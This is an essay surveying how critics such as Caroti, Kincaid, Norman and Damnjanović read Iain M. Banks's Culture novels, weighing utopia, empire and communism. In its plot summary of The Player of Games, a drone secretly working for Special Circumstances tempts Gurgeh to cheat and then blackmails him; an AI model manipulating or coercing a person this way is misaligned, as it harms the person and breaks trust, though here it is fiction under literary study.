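# How scholars read Iain M. Banks's Culture novels

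## The Culture novels and the people who study them

The Culture is an imaginary galactic society in which humans and conscious machines live together without money, poverty or a formal government. It appears in nine novels and a collection of shorter pieces, published between 1987 and 2012. Their author, the Scottish novelist Iain Banks (1954–2013), added an "M." to his name for science fiction and usually left it out for everything else. He was a socialist and an atheist, and he wrote the series partly to reclaim space opera, large-scale adventure fiction set among the stars, from the right-wing American writers he had read when young.

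Literary critics, political theorists and philosophers have argued about the books since the 1990s, mostly about the society and much less about the plots.

### How the Culture works

*A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) gives the fullest description of the society. Banks's friend Ken MacLeod, also a science-fiction writer, posted the essay to the internet discussion network Usenet in August 1994. The Culture began as a loose federation of seven or eight humanoid species, none from Earth, formed about nine thousand years before the stories take place. It now has some thirty trillion people, few of whom live on planets. Most live on Orbitals, ring-shaped artificial worlds about three million kilometres across, each with room for perhaps fifty billion inhabitants. Others live on ships, the largest of which are kilometres long and carry millions.

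This post-scarcity society can make whatever anyone wants at no real cost, so money has no use and nobody has to work. Genetic engineering has given people glands that release mood-altering drugs on command, lives of three and a half to four centuries, and the ability to change sex over about a year by wishing it. Banks admits that some of this is wish-fulfilment, but he also gives it a political use. If the Culture treated one sex better than the other, people would gradually change to the favoured sex until the imbalance became obvious. If most citizens chose to spend their lives drugged, everyone would know that something was wrong with ordinary life.

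Machines run most of the Culture. The most powerful are the Minds, superintelligent machines that control the ships and usually the Orbitals too. Banks writes that a Mind is to its ship as a human brain is to the body. On an Orbital, the Mind manages transport, manufacturing and communications, and people talk to it through a small device called a terminal. Drones are conscious machines about as intelligent as humans. Minds, drones and humans all count as citizens.

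The Culture relies on what Banks calls manners instead of laws. A rude person stops getting invited to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and followed for life by a "slap-drone", a machine meant to prevent a second killing. Political decisions are made by referendum. Anyone may propose a vote on anything at any time, and everyone the result would affect, human or machine, has one vote. A Mind or some other supervising machine then carries out the decision. The most serious vote in the Culture's history came before its war with the Idirans, a religious and expansionist species. Ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority, known as the Peace faction, declared itself neutral, and parts of it never rejoined the Culture.

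Some readers question how democratic the Culture is. The critic Alan Jacobs (2009), in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, finds nothing in it that deserves to be called government and concludes that the Minds hold all the power. The political scientist Ivana Damnjanović (2023), in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, remarks that the novel *Excession* (1996) somewhat undermines the picture of universal voting. Banks concedes that a starship limits what its passengers can sensibly vote on, and that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen". The Culture can be both a democracy and ruled by Minds, since its citizens vote but the machines hold nearly all the means of carrying out or ignoring the result.

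Contact is the part of the Culture that finds, studies and deals with other civilisations. Its secret service, Special Circumstances, spies, manipulates and occasionally kills, often through mercenaries hired from elsewhere. Jacobs quotes an exchange in *Use of Weapons* (1990) in which the agent Diziet Sma tells Cheradenine Zakalwe, a mercenary the service is recruiting, that Special Circumstances deals in "the moral equivalent of black holes", places where the usual rules of right and wrong break down. Zakalwe replies that to some people this might sound like an excuse for behaving badly, and Sma concedes that it may be no more than that.

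In an appendix to *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first Culture novel, Banks explains why such a comfortable society goes looking for other people to help. The Culture can satisfy every desire from its own resources except the desire to feel useful.

### Banks's own case for the Culture

Banks thought that something like the Culture's politics would follow from living in space. On a planet, he argues in the 1994 essay, power depends on territory, and a state can surround a rebellious district and starve it out. A ship or space habitat has to supply nearly all its own needs, and some habitats can leave, so a distant government has little to withhold from them. It could easily destroy a rebel habitat, because life support is fragile, but it would then lose whatever the habitat produced. Banks also reckons that a government that kills a hundred rebels will soon face two or three hundred. He allows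 that the government may win this contest again and again, but thinks a single rebel victory would be enough to end it.

The second half of Banks's argument is that people who live for generations in a habitat, where the outside would kill them, depend on one another and on their machinery. He expects this to produce common ownership within each habitat and loose, casual relations between habitats, which he summarizes as "socialism within, anarchy without".

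Neither half of the argument is conclusive. The rebels need to win only once if their victory lasts, but apart from the general difficulty of policing anything in space, Banks gives little reason to think it would. Shared dependence on an air supply might make people cooperate, but it might equally give power to whoever controls the air, and in the Culture the Minds control it.

He also defends economic planning, a view he calls "profoundly unfashionable". He argues that a market does not distinguish between unused matter and suffering people. He thinks planners can pursue agreed goals if ordinary citizens help set them, but that real planned economies never gave citizens that role. The Culture has since moved beyond planning too, to such abundance that its economy is hardly a separate part of life.

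Banks states that "nothing and nobody in the Culture is exploited". He argues that any routine job can go to a machine too simple to be conscious, which is no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a fruit tree. Where a job needs an intelligent supervisor, the Culture keeps the work light and interesting enough to feel like a hobby.

Banks came back to the point when Jude Roberts (2014), then writing a doctorate on the Culture, interviewed him by email between April and June 2010. Roberts asked what stopped the Culture from being a utopia for some that harmed others out of sight. Banks replied that there were no downtrodden masses keeping it going. At its worst, he said, the Culture resembles a lady of the manor who carries baskets of food to the villagers. The lady's household may have helped make the village poor, but the Culture did nothing to cause the misery it tries to relieve.

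The reply works against a charge of economic exploitation, at least if one accepts Banks's stipulation that the factory machines feel nothing. It is less convincing about the conscious machines. Banks says that the Culture designs them, within broad limits, to want to live and to enjoy thinking. The literary scholar Joseph Norman discusses them under the heading of "willing slaves" in his doctoral thesis, *The Culture of ‘The Culture’* (2017). The reply also doesn't cover harm done by meddling. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture secretly interferes with the caste system of a species called the Chelgrians and sets off a civil war. Roberts asked Banks whether this showed that the Culture's method, which relies on statistics about past interventions, was fundamentally flawed. Banks thought it showed only that nobody gets it right every time. He said that the Culture admits the mistake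 and adds the failure to its statistics, which makes later interventions more cautious.

Banks was open about his affection for the Culture. Jacobs records that he told CNN it was his "secular heaven", and when Roberts asked how far his writing endorsed the Culture's point of view, he answered, "Probably too much", and added, "La Culture: c'est moi". He described its politics to her as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons" and was astonished to hear that some critics took it for an American libertarian ideal. The confusion has persisted among admirers, and Damnjanović finds it baffling that Elon Musk called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described.

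Banks loved the Culture but did not predict that such a society would come about. He told Roberts that an idealistic utopia needs post-scarcity technology, while a practical one is any society that runs for the benefit of all and keeps suffering as low as its means allow. By that definition, hunter-gatherers could have a practical utopia. He doubted that human beings could manage even that without changing their genes, because he thought the species too xenophobic and too quick to turn to violence.

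### Why readers see the Culture from its edges

The books show very little of this contentment. The main character of *Consider Phlebas* is Horza, a mercenary who loathes the Culture and fights for the Idirans. *The Player of Games* (1988) begins with an ordinary citizen, the board-game champion Gurgeh, but Special Circumstances soon sends him to a cruel foreign empire and uses him to help bring it down. Zakalwe is a hired soldier. In the novella "The State of the Art", set on Earth in 1977, a Contact crew member decides to stay among the humans. The narrator of another story has left the Culture out of boredom and distaste for its dirty work.

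Banks deliberately opened the series from the point of view of an enemy of the Culture. Norman points out that Banks had drafted two other Culture novels before *Consider Phlebas* and could have started with *The Player of Games*, whose hero might have shown readers around as in an old-fashioned utopia. Early reviewers disagreed about what Banks was doing. John Clute thought *Consider Phlebas* subverted space opera, while Colin Greenland thought it conformed to the genre throughout.

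Banks gave practical reasons. He told the website io9 that books that merely praised the Culture would "induce nothing but yawns", and that nearly all its business was "totally, boringly peaceful". In Time's *Iain Banks*, an interview about the novel *Matter* (2008), he said that advanced technology solves too many of the problems a plot needs, which is one reason so many of the stories take place on the "barbarous peripheries".

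Banks says in his 1994 essay that Contact is a tiny part of the Culture and no more typical of it than an army is of a peaceful country, yet Contact and its agents fill the novels. This skews the evidence available to critics. Those who judge the Culture by the novels' plots are judging it largely by its secret service. Critics who look at its home life instead have far fewer scenes to go on and tend to lean on the essay and the interviews, where Banks is vouching for his own invention. Norman thinks Banks's intentions deserve respect but do not settle the matter, since a writer may put things into a book that he would not approve of. That seems right, and it bears on the word "empire", which Banks rejected for the Culture but several critics have used anyway.

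### The scholarship since the 1990s

Carolyn Brown published one of the earlier academic essays in 1996, on the Culture as a "heterotopia", Michel Foucault's word for a place of unsettling difference. The journal *Foundation* published three more in summer 1999. *Utopias Module Week 12* (Sawyer, 2008) lists them as set reading for a university course. Simon Guerrier treated the Culture as a critical utopia, the theorist Tom Moylan's term for utopian fiction that keeps the hope of a better society but shows its faults. William Hardesty read *Use of Weapons* as a counter-narrative to utopia, and Tim Middleton wrote a general introduction to Banks's science fiction.

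In the next decade scholarship on the Culture became more political. Chris Brown wrote about the Culture in an international relations journal in 2001 as a case of intervention by a liberal utopia, and Ronnie Lippens wrote in 2002 on peace in *The Player of Games*. Mendlesohn's *The Dialectic of Decadence and Utopia in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Novels* (2005) considered the Culture's ideals alongside its idleness. Patricia Kerslake discussed the Culture in a 2007 book on empire in science fiction. In 2008 Patrick Thaddeus Jackson and James Heilman examined how the Culture, as a liberal society, deals with outsiders, and Sherryl Vint wrote on its cultural imperialism.

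Books on the Culture novels came late. *The Transgressive Iain Banks* (2013), a collection edited by Martyn Colebrook and Katharine Cox, deals mainly with the mainstream novels, though Norman and William Stephenson contributed chapters on the Culture. The collection that Nick Hubble, Esther MacCallum-Stewart and Norman edited in 2018 covers only the science fiction. There are also three single-author studies. Simone Caroti's book-by-book introduction (2015) defends the Culture as a utopia. Paul Kincaid's survey of Banks's science fiction (2017) finds the Culture utopian at home but the opposite abroad. Norman's book (2021), based on his thesis, treats utopia as a continuing process.

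*Why the Culture Wins* (2017), by the philosopher Joseph Heath, denies that the Culture is a political community in any traditional sense. Katarzyna Fetlińska completed a doctorate in Warsaw on mind and brain in Banks's fiction in 2019. Indrajit Patra published a postcolonial reading in 2020, and Damnjanović's 2023 article argues that the Culture is communist.

Critics disagree about what kind of society the Culture is. Norman's book collects the names they have given it, and Damnjanović reprints the list of about twenty. The more positive names include "critical utopia", "liberal utopia", "anarcho-communist" and "spacefaring socialist minarchy" (a minarchy is a state with the fewest possible functions). The hostile ones include "liberal empire", "hegemony", "fallible dystopia" and "totalitarian".

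Critics disagree less than the list suggests. Some of the names describe the Culture's economy and others its conduct abroad, so a critic can use several of them at once. Norman's thesis traces "liberal utopia" and "liberal empire" to the same page of Jackson and Heilman's essay, and Damnjanović calls the choice between utopia and empire a false dilemma. But some of the names do conflict, since a society cannot be both anarchist and totalitarian. To choose between those two, a critic has to decide what the Minds are doing when they carry out the citizens' wishes.

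Sawyer had already put most of this to students as open questions in course notes from 2008. Is the Culture a utopia, or a society sliding into decadence? When it interferes in other civilisations, is it rescuing people from oppression or building an empire by politer means? Are its humans the Minds' fellow citizens, or closer to their pets?

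## Is the Culture a utopia? Caroti, Kincaid and Norman

Since Thomas More published *Utopia* in 1516, readers have argued over whether the word means a good place, a place that doesn't exist, or both. Critics of the Culture novels also define utopia in several ways, as Damnjanović points out. So two critics may agree about everything the Culture does and still disagree about whether to call it a utopia.

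The Culture isn't perfect, so a critic who expects a utopia to be perfect can conclude that it isn't one. Paul Kincaid sometimes seems to expect perfection, while Simone Caroti and Joseph Norman don't, which partly explains their disagreement.

### A utopia with faults

In *The Culture Series of Iain M. Banks* (2015), Caroti reads the novels as critical utopias in Tom Moylan's sense. Moylan set out the idea in *Demand the Impossible* (1986), a study of American novels of the 1970s such as Ursula Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*. In older utopias, a visitor typically gets a tour, and the inhabitants explain how well everything works. The novelists Moylan studied had given up on blueprints for a perfect society but still wanted a better world. They wrote about the conflicts between the utopia and the society it opposed, and they gave the utopia faults that its own people still had to put right.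 Finding a fault in the utopia isn't enough to refute such a book, since the author put the faults there on purpose.

Caroti discusses the series in order of publication, and Edward Carmien (2020), in his review *The Culture Series of Iain M. Banks*, thinks this approach shows that Banks never asked the same question twice. Caroti pairs *Excession*, in which the Culture meets an object far beyond its own powers, with *Inversions* (1998), in which, as most readers understand it, Culture agents live in disguise in a much less advanced society. He reads the first as a look upward and outward and the second as a look downward and inward.

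Carmien quotes Caroti's claim that Banks "did reclaim the moral high ground for the left". In a 1975 essay that Norman quotes, Le Guin complained that American science fiction mistook military virtues for ethical ones and never considered socialism. Banks kept the battles and the enormous ships but changed who deserved the reader's sympathy. Horza despises the Culture throughout *Consider Phlebas*, yet Balveda, the Culture agent opposing him, saves his life at least twice, and Norman thinks readers generally end up on her side. Caroti admits that other writers had begun to reform space opera before Banks.

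The agent Diziet Sma is important to Caroti because she belongs to the Culture but works at its edge. People who grow up in the Culture are usually no good at dirty tricks, so Sma recruits outsiders such as Zakalwe. Carmien quotes Caroti's description of her as a citizen of the fringe, "the place where utopia meets its twin", where the right choice changes every time. Caroti thinks her work deals with cases that the Culture's principles don't settle in advance, though a hostile critic could take it as proof that the Culture is a fraud.

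Caroti's reading explains why Banks, who adored the Culture, wrote so much about its worst moments. It proves less about the Culture itself, because "critical utopia" describes a kind of book, and a novel can keep the hope of a better society alive even if the society in it treats foreigners badly. It is also hard to say what the Culture would have to do to stop being a utopia if every fault counts as part of the design.

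### Kincaid's divided Culture

Caroti objects to the usual division of Banks's work into science fiction and everything else. He calls it artificial and thinks all the novels could pass as science fiction, according to The Green Man Review's *Simone Caroti’s The Culture Series of Iain M. Banks*. Kincaid (2017) builds all of *Iain M. Banks* on a similar objection, but takes a much less friendly view of the Culture.

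Kincaid reads the two sets of novels together and finds divided people in both. He connects them with the Scottish psychiatrist R. D. Laing, whose *The Divided Self* (1960) describes patients who hide what they feel to be their real self behind a false one. Letson, in *Russell Letson reviews Iain M. Banks by Paul Kincaid*, says that Laing's influence may not be direct. Kincaid also connects these divided people with Scottish fiction of the 1980s. Janice Bogstad (2019), in her review *Iain M. Banks*, picks out his argument that Alasdair Gray's novel *Lanark* (1981) influenced Banks's *The Bridge* (1986), whose three main characters seem to be parts of one man who has crashed his car.

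Kincaid finds a similar split in the Culture. In a passage that Damnjanović quotes, Kincaid writes that for Banks utopia lies in "the individual experience of those living in the Culture". He locates "anti-utopia" in its dealings with other societies. This answer is attractive because it allows both a citizen on an Orbital and a Chelgrian who lost a family in the civil war to be right about the Culture, despite the very different accounts they would give of it.

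But Kincaid also has doubts about life within the Culture. Nick Hubble, who supervised Norman's thesis, collected Kincaid's harsher remarks in a review of his book for Strange Horizons. Kincaid says that meeting everyone's material and social needs is "not sufficient for a full and meaningful life", and that abundance does not make people less petty. If he is right, the Culture's citizens are comfortable but may not live in a utopia.

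Kincaid and Hubble disagree most sharply about "The State of the Art". Kincaid treats Linter, the crew member who gives up the Culture for Earth, as the main character. He thinks the story shows that we should not wish to live in the Culture, even though Banks said he wanted to live there himself. Hubble replies that Sma narrates the story and sees Linter as merely selfish. The ship's Mind compares him to someone who has nursed an injured bird and won't let it go once it has recovered. Hubble allows that readers may still prefer Linter's short life on Earth to a long one in the Culture, but finds nothing in the story that encourages them to. Hubble's reading is more convincing because, although Linter gets to make his case, the story doesn't endorse it.

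They also disagree about the end of *The Player of Games*, where Gurgeh, the novel's great individualist, plays the emperor of Azad at the game on which the empire is founded. Kincaid thinks Gurgeh has to "become a barbarian" to win, and he takes this as evidence that Banks put the individual before everything else. Hubble thinks Gurgeh wins by playing as the Culture would fight, which would mean he wins only when he stops playing as an individualist. He falls back, lets the emperor overrun his territory and trusts the system he has built there to convert its invaders.

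### Norman and the problem of religion

Norman doesn't think a utopia is ever finished, so he doesn't need to show that the Culture is a finished one. He treats it as a culture in the gardener's sense as well as the anthropologist's, calling it "something that you do, as well as somewhere you live". He takes his method from the critic Fredric Jameson, who argues that a society's faults are so entangled that nobody can mend one without disturbing the others, and that utopian writing is valuable because it keeps the idea of a complete break alive.

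Norman looks for six such breaks, with scarcity, empire, the limits of the body, patriarchy, religion and the separation of art from ordinary life, and asks how complete each one is. He thinks the Culture has left scarcity and class behind. In his view, its people control ageing and can choose when to die, but they remain recognisably human. They have overthrown patriarchy but still hold some old assumptions about what men and women are like.

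The Culture is an atheist society, yet it has many of the things that religions promise. People can record their minds and come back from the dead, or go on living in a virtual afterlife. The Culture's Minds have powers that one character calls close to those of a god. Norman essentially argues that engineering supplies all of this, so nobody needs faith to believe in it. Caroti seems to take a similar view. In a passage reproduced on Goodreads' *The Culture Series of Iain M. Banks Quotes*, he writes, "If the universe doesn't care, we can do so ourselves".

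Norman then argues that Banks uses these inventions against religion. In *Surface Detail* (2010), the dead who stay too long in a virtual heaven grow bored or go mad, and some heavens let them fade instead. Other civilisations in the novel run virtual hells. Their defenders say the fear of punishment keeps the living honest, while the Culture regards the hells as torture and wants them abolished. Norman takes this as an attack on any religion that governs people by threatening them with hell.

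The Minds are more difficult. The literary scholar Timothy Baker argues that every society in this kind of fiction finds itself a godlike being, whether or not the being is really divine. Norman replies that the Minds make mistakes, can die, and are forbidden to read people's thoughts. He adds that people originally built them and that nobody worships them. Most of this shows only that the Minds aren't gods, and Baker never said they were. The lack of worship is a better reply, although people can depend completely on a power without worshipping it.

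Norman describes the Culture as a utopia still under construction. His conclusion that it has broken completely with religion may be true, but it doesn't fit that idea well, since a complete break is a finished process. The idea works better for sex and gender, where he finds the Culture lagging behind its own ideals.

Norman's definition of utopia is also very broad. Jeremy Brett, in *Review of The Culture of "The Culture"*, reports that in the published book Norman calls the Culture a kind of utopia in the sociologist Ruth Levitas's sense, "the expression of desire for a better way of living and of being". Banks's novels fit that definition, but so would a novel about people who wanted a better society and failed to get one.

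### Why the Culture will not Sublime

Norman thinks Subliming comes closer than anything else in the series to bringing religion back. A civilisation that Sublimes leaves the material universe, often all at once, for a higher form of existence that nobody can properly describe. Subliming is the normal end for an advanced society. The Culture could have Sublimed thousands of years ago, but nearly all of it has stayed.

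Kincaid holds this against both the Culture and Banks. Hubble takes him to mean that the Culture is afraid of death and too fond of its pleasures to risk the unknown. Kincaid thinks the series was essentially complete before its last three novels, *Matter*, *Surface Detail* and *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), and Letson reports that he finds they go over old ground. Bogstad adds that Kincaid complains that the Culture is no longer the focus of these books, and that he seems to have expected Banks to bring it to the point of Subliming.

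Bogstad disagrees with Kincaid and suggests that he has confused his own expectations with Banks's plans. She thinks the late novels broaden Banks's treatment of spiritual questions and of what people owe to each other. In her view, Banks never meant the Culture to be a finished utopia. She compares the Culture to a Bodhisattva, a figure in Buddhism who stays on earth to guide others.

Good evidence supports her. Norman quotes Banks as saying that he started to think properly about the Sublime only after readers kept asking about it, so he can hardly have been leading up to the Culture's departure since the 1980s. The novels also give the Culture a reason to stay. According to *Excession*, those who Sublime stop caring about goodness, fairness and justice. If the Culture went, it would have to abandon everyone it is trying to help. As for Kincaid's separate complaint about focus, the Culture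 was never at the centre of the action for long, even in *Consider Phlebas*.

A detail in *Look to Windward* complicates the defence. The Culture has learned that a perfect artificial intelligence always leaves by Subliming, so it builds its Minds with imperfections. This fits Caroti's reading rather well, since the Culture needs flaws to stay and be useful. But it also means that the Minds, its most powerful citizens, stay partly because of how the Culture made them.

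### The case for communism

Damnjanović thinks critics have wasted effort choosing between utopia and empire, since the Culture is in some ways both and neither word captures its politics. She prefers "Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism", an internet slogan that appeared around 2015. The slogan grew out of the writer Aaron Bastani's idea that automation could abolish work and scarcity. Online activists added the rest of the phrase, partly to combine Marxism with the politics of gender and sexuality.

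Damnjanović tests the Culture against six features of communist society. Marx refused to describe that society in detail, so the list comes from the political theorist Bertell Ollman, who assembled it in 1977 from Marx's scattered remarks. Under communism, people would move freely between kinds of work, live chiefly with and for others, own no private property and master nature. Nobody would coerce them, and the old divisions of nation, class, race and religion would disappear.

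She finds five of the six in the Culture. For the freedom to change occupations, she cites a scholar in *Use of Weapons* who studies alien religions but also likes to clean tables, because it lets him finish something. For the end of property, she cites Li, a Contact crew member in "The State of the Art" who insists on being paid. His ship makes him a diamond the size of his fist, but he soon loses interest and leaves it lying about.

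The one feature Damnjanović cannot find in the Culture is life with and for others. She calls the Culture extremely individualistic, citing Kincaid's claim that Banks always put the individual first. Hubble's account of Gurgeh's victory counts against that claim, and so does the Culture's need to feel useful. But if Damnjanović is right about the individualism, her label fits the Culture less well than a score of five out of six suggests. A society whose members mainly please themselves could have all the machines and abundance in Bastani's programme and still lack what attracted many communists to communism.

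The claim that nobody coerces anybody is also doubtful. Damnjanović herself quotes a scene in which Sma says "We have our orders" and is told that they are "agreed-on courses of action". In another, a ship is free to disobey advice but in practice has to follow it. A murderer who is followed by a slap-drone for life is probably being coerced too.

"Communism" is still a better description of the Culture's economy than "utopia", because it describes who owns things and how people work. But using it doesn't settle the argument it was meant to replace, about whether the Culture is a utopia. Damnjanović concludes that the Culture acts as an empire towards others and that nobody can be sure what the Minds want. She still calls the Culture utopian, in the sense that it can inspire people and point to possible futures.

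### Does the Culture change?

In a note to her article, Damnjanović questions Kincaid's claim that the Culture escapes the usual problems of utopias by being "dynamic, ever changing". The claim puzzles her because the Culture in the novels seems to her to be the opposite. In *Use of Weapons* an outsider tells a woman from the Culture that "your stasis is your society", and Banks repeatedly describes even everyday technology as changing very slowly. The series covers just over a thousand years by Norman's dating, and about four centuries more by Kincaid's.

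Kincaid calls the Culture dynamic but doesn't seem entirely convinced. Letson quotes his description of the Culture in *Excession* as "a deeply conservative society", too attached to its comforts to be at ease with risk or change. Norman agrees that the Culture is dynamic, describing it as in constant flux, always examining itself, and unlikely ever to reach an end state.

Some of this disagreement arises because critics don't say what is supposed to change. People in the Culture are always changing their lives. They switch sex, take up new work, move thousands of light years and sometimes leave for good. The Culture's institutions and values change much less, and personal freedom may even help keep them stable. Banks argues, for example, that the freedom to change sex would keep the sexes equal, so many individual changes would leave the society as it was.

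Norman's evidence mostly fits this picture. The major breaks he describes, with scarcity, class and religion, happened before the novels begin. His favourite image for the Culture is a fractal, a shape that repeats the same pattern at every scale. He describes the Culture spreading through the galaxy with its central values present at every level, but a fractal can grow forever without changing its pattern. His case is stronger when he points to unresolved questions of gender and to the Culture's habit of studying its own failures, but these involve adjustments to a settled way of life.

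Damnjanović is therefore closer to the truth about the Culture's institutions, though her case has weak points too. The remark about stasis comes from a character who criticizes the Culture, so it is not an admission by Banks. She also assumes that a perfect society has no need to change, which is the idea of utopia that Moylan's novelists had rejected. Caroti could accept that the Culture changes slowly and still call the novels critical utopias.

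Her best point is that the Culture can stay much as it is partly because the people who find this stability unbearable go and change other societies instead. She compares Contact with a passage in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), in which the political theorist Francis Fukuyama suggests that peaceful democracies benefit from having a troubled world outside them to absorb their most ambitious citizens. Fukuyama adds that whether this is good for the outside world "is a different matter".

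## Does the Culture rescue other societies or rule them?

In *The Player of Games*, the Culture faces an enemy that almost nobody would defend, the Empire of Azad. The empire shares its name with a very complicated board game. People's skill at the game decides their place in society, and the winner of the game's main tournament becomes emperor. The sociologist Werner Binder (2020), in *A Liberal Order Beyond Earth?*, notes that one of the empire's three sexes ruthlessly exploits the other two, and that people who lose bets on the game often lose a limb. Sawyer thinks that when a drone shows Gurgeh the empire's broadcasts of sex and torture, the empire stops being a game and becomes a real evil.

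Special Circumstances wants the empire gone and needs Gurgeh to enter the tournament. He is reluctant, so a drone secretly working for Special Circumstances tempts him to cheat in a game at home and then blackmails him. Facing defeat, the emperor turns on his own court and dies, and the empire collapses. Gurgeh learns only after the last match that the Culture had threatened to take over the empire if he won, and he never finds out whether the threat was a bluff.

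The plan works because the game holds the empire together. Heath treats Azad as a thought experiment about a society whose culture and institutions fit each other as tightly as possible, so that a foreigner who beats the emperor at the game can bring down the empire. The critic David Farnell, whom Norman quotes, calls the plan "preemptive regime change".

Gurgeh goes home after the empire falls, so Banks says very little about what happened to ordinary Azadians. The end of such an empire sounds like a good result, but readers have to trust that whatever followed was better.

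It is harder to argue that anyone consented. At home, the Culture gives everyone affected by a decision a vote, but nobody in Azad voted on this one. A defender could reply that slaves can't hold a referendum on their own freedom. That is a fair reply about the empire's victims, but it doesn't apply to Gurgeh, whom Special Circumstances could have asked. In *The State at Play*, Horová (2022) reads the novel as a critique of empire and its troubled relationship with the individual. The Culture's treatment of Gurgeh belongs in that critique too.

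Farnell thinks the Culture is "forced into morally difficult positions" as it struggles to survive among other civilisations. That seems too generous in the case of Azad, which is far away and much too weak to threaten the Culture. The Culture chose to act because it expected to do more good than harm, so its justification depends heavily on how it could know that.

### Proving it with statistics

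Banks told an interviewer in 2010 that the Culture "can prove statistically that interfering is the right thing". Norman, who quotes the remark, takes it to mean that Special Circumstances judges its missions by the suffering they prevent and cause.

*Consider Phlebas* suggests how long such a proof might take. Binder describes how millions of citizens protested against the Idiran war by going into digital hibernation, asking to be woken only when the Culture could show statistically that the war had been justified. The war caused 851.4 billion casualties, and it was hundreds of years before the Culture decided that the war had prevented more suffering than it caused and woke the sleepers. Balveda, the agent who had opposed Horza, was one of them, and she chose to die a few months after waking.

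The Culture could count the casualties, but it had to estimate how many people would have suffered if it had stayed out. It also had good reason to want the estimate to show that intervening was right.

In "The State of the Art", the Culture considers changing Earth's development but, as Norman points out, decides to leave the planet alone as a control experiment. A control is useful for judging whether the Culture's interventions help other societies, but this one lets Earth's wars and famines continue, and nobody on Earth agreed to take part.

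Even good statistics show only how interventions turn out on average, and adding the Chelgrian civil war to them does not help the Chelgrians. The Culture also gathers the figures itself and decides what counts as a good outcome. Sometimes a civilisation of about equal power can restrain it. In *Matter*, one such civilisation, the Morthanveld, forbids outsiders to modernise the kingdoms on the artificial planet Sursamen. But *The Culture Against Patriarchy* (Martín Alegre, 2021) observes that a Culture envoy secretly does so anyway.

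Banks could invent whatever figures he liked for the lives saved by the Culture's interference. The novels can therefore explore what a society ought to do if it knew that interference saved lives, but they are not evidence that a real government could know this.

### A liberal power with nothing to gain

According to Norman, Chris Brown argued in his 2001 article that the missions of Special Circumstances make the Culture both like and unlike the West. Brown concluded that the Culture represents "the best of what, in the absence of scarcity, the West could become".

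In *Chris Brown on The Hydrogen Sonata*, Brown (2012) later described the Culture's interference as humanitarian intervention and connected it with the "Responsibility to Protect", the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. The comparison fits the Culture's motives better than its procedures. Under the version that United Nations members adopted in 2005, the Security Council has to authorise any use of force, whereas Special Circumstances needs no permission from outside the Culture.

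Brown also complains that the Culture's power spoils some of the stories, because its Minds are effectively omnipotent beside less advanced societies and its agents are effectively invulnerable. This power is also a moral problem, because the Culture usually has far fewer selfish reasons to be careful than a Western government, which may lose soldiers and then an election if it invades another country.

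Banks didn't equate Western governments with the Culture. Norman quotes MacLeod's recollection that Banks opposed every war Britain fought in his lifetime except NATO's war over Kosovo, which its supporters defended as a humanitarian rescue. He tore up his passport in protest at the invasion of Iraq. He therefore doesn't seem to have opposed intervention in principle, but he distrusted most of the governments that practised it.

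Binder finds the Culture useful because it wants nothing material from anyone and so has only its beliefs to fight for. Critics can always suspect a real power of fighting for oil or trade. He argues, following the sociologists Émile Durkheim and Jeffrey Alexander, that liberal societies hold certain things sacred, such as individual freedom, and define themselves against an opposite, which for the Culture is authoritarian rule. The Idirans did not directly threaten the Culture, but Banks writes that staying out of the war would have meant "the surrender of its soul".

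But a society that holds freedom sacred contradicts itself when it manipulates people to free them. Binder explains this through Max Weber, who argued in a 1919 lecture that anyone who enters politics makes a contract with "diabolical powers", because good ends may require violence and good intentions may lead to disaster. In the Culture, Special Circumstances makes this contract for everyone else. Binder describes the organization as a buffer that lets the other citizens keep a clear conscience, and they readily disown its agents when a mission fails.

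Binder is fairly forgiving of the Culture. He thinks it learns from its failures and respects individual conscience, because any citizen can dissent or leave. But only its own citizens have that freedom, and an Azadian who disapproved of the Culture's plan could not opt out of the fall of Azad.

Jacobs is more troubled that the Culture's citizens seem to need other people's suffering to give their own lives meaning. Binder considers this unavoidable, since strong meanings depend on strong opposites. He may be right, but that explains the need without making it more admirable. Banks leaves greed out, so he can show that an intervention may go wrong without it, but not how much greed matters when real states intervene.

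### The civil war in *Look to Windward*

The Culture helps egalitarian Chelgrian politicians to power, expecting them to end the caste system. The war that follows kills billions. Later, a bereaved Chelgrian soldier visits a Culture Orbital on a suicide mission to destroy it.

In *Outside Context Problems* (2008), Jackson and Heilman say the Culture is based on "individual liberty, equality, and reason" (quoted in Martín Alegre). They mean that it uses reason both to choose its actions and to justify them. This makes it especially hard for the Culture to deal with people who reject all three principles. It can't argue them out of a caste system if they don't accept its kind of argument, so it is tempted to act without their knowledge.

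Jackson called this "the dilemma of liberal empire" in a 2013 tribute to Banks on the blog Duck of Minerva. He thought the Culture's interventions went wrong when it took too little account of "irrational" things such as religion. The plot of *Look to Windward* supports him. The Chelgrians believe that their war dead can't enter heaven until someone avenges them, so an apology from the Culture is of little use. But religion explains the revenge better than it explains the war, because people humiliated by a caste system need no religious reason to fight their former masters.

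In a 2008 essay, Sherryl Vint reads the novel as a study of cultural imperialism, in which a society spreads its way of life instead of seizing land. Norman also quotes her remark, from a 2007 book, that the Culture understands good works as "policing the universe" so that others move towards its own "enlightened standard". On this view, a better forecast would not have solved the problem, because even if the Culture had ended the caste system peacefully, it would have replaced the Chelgrians' values with its own.

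Vint is right that a successful plan can still be an imposition. But the Chelgrians did not all have the same stake in their culture, and anyone who defends it against outsiders has to say whether the lowest castes would want it defended. Her argument is stronger against the Culture's secrecy, because the Culture could have argued openly against caste instead of secretly interfering in Chelgrian politics.

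*Matter* offers a more sympathetic case. Djan Seriy Anaplian is a princess on Sursamen whose father gives her to the Culture in return for its envoy's help. The envoy insists that the choice is hers, though she was raised to obey. Martín Alegre describes how she comes to see her home as barbaric and joins Special Circumstances, partly to change other societies like it. Her later approval is good evidence that the Culture rescued her, but it isn't conclusive, because she judges her old life by values she learned in the Culture.

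Norman thinks *Look to Windward* is partly about the Culture's atonement for the war. Yet the book ends with the Culture sending a weapon to kill two of the plotters in deliberately horrifying ways. The Culture regrets what it did to the Chelgrians but still decides by itself how to punish the plotters.

### Intervention as a way of spreading

Heath is more interested in what intervention does for the Culture than in whether its people mean well. He argues that a culture normally helps a society to feed, defend and organise itself. A society under constant threat admires courage, for example, and an industrial one prizes punctuality. The cultures of Rome and Han China spread largely because their institutions worked well.

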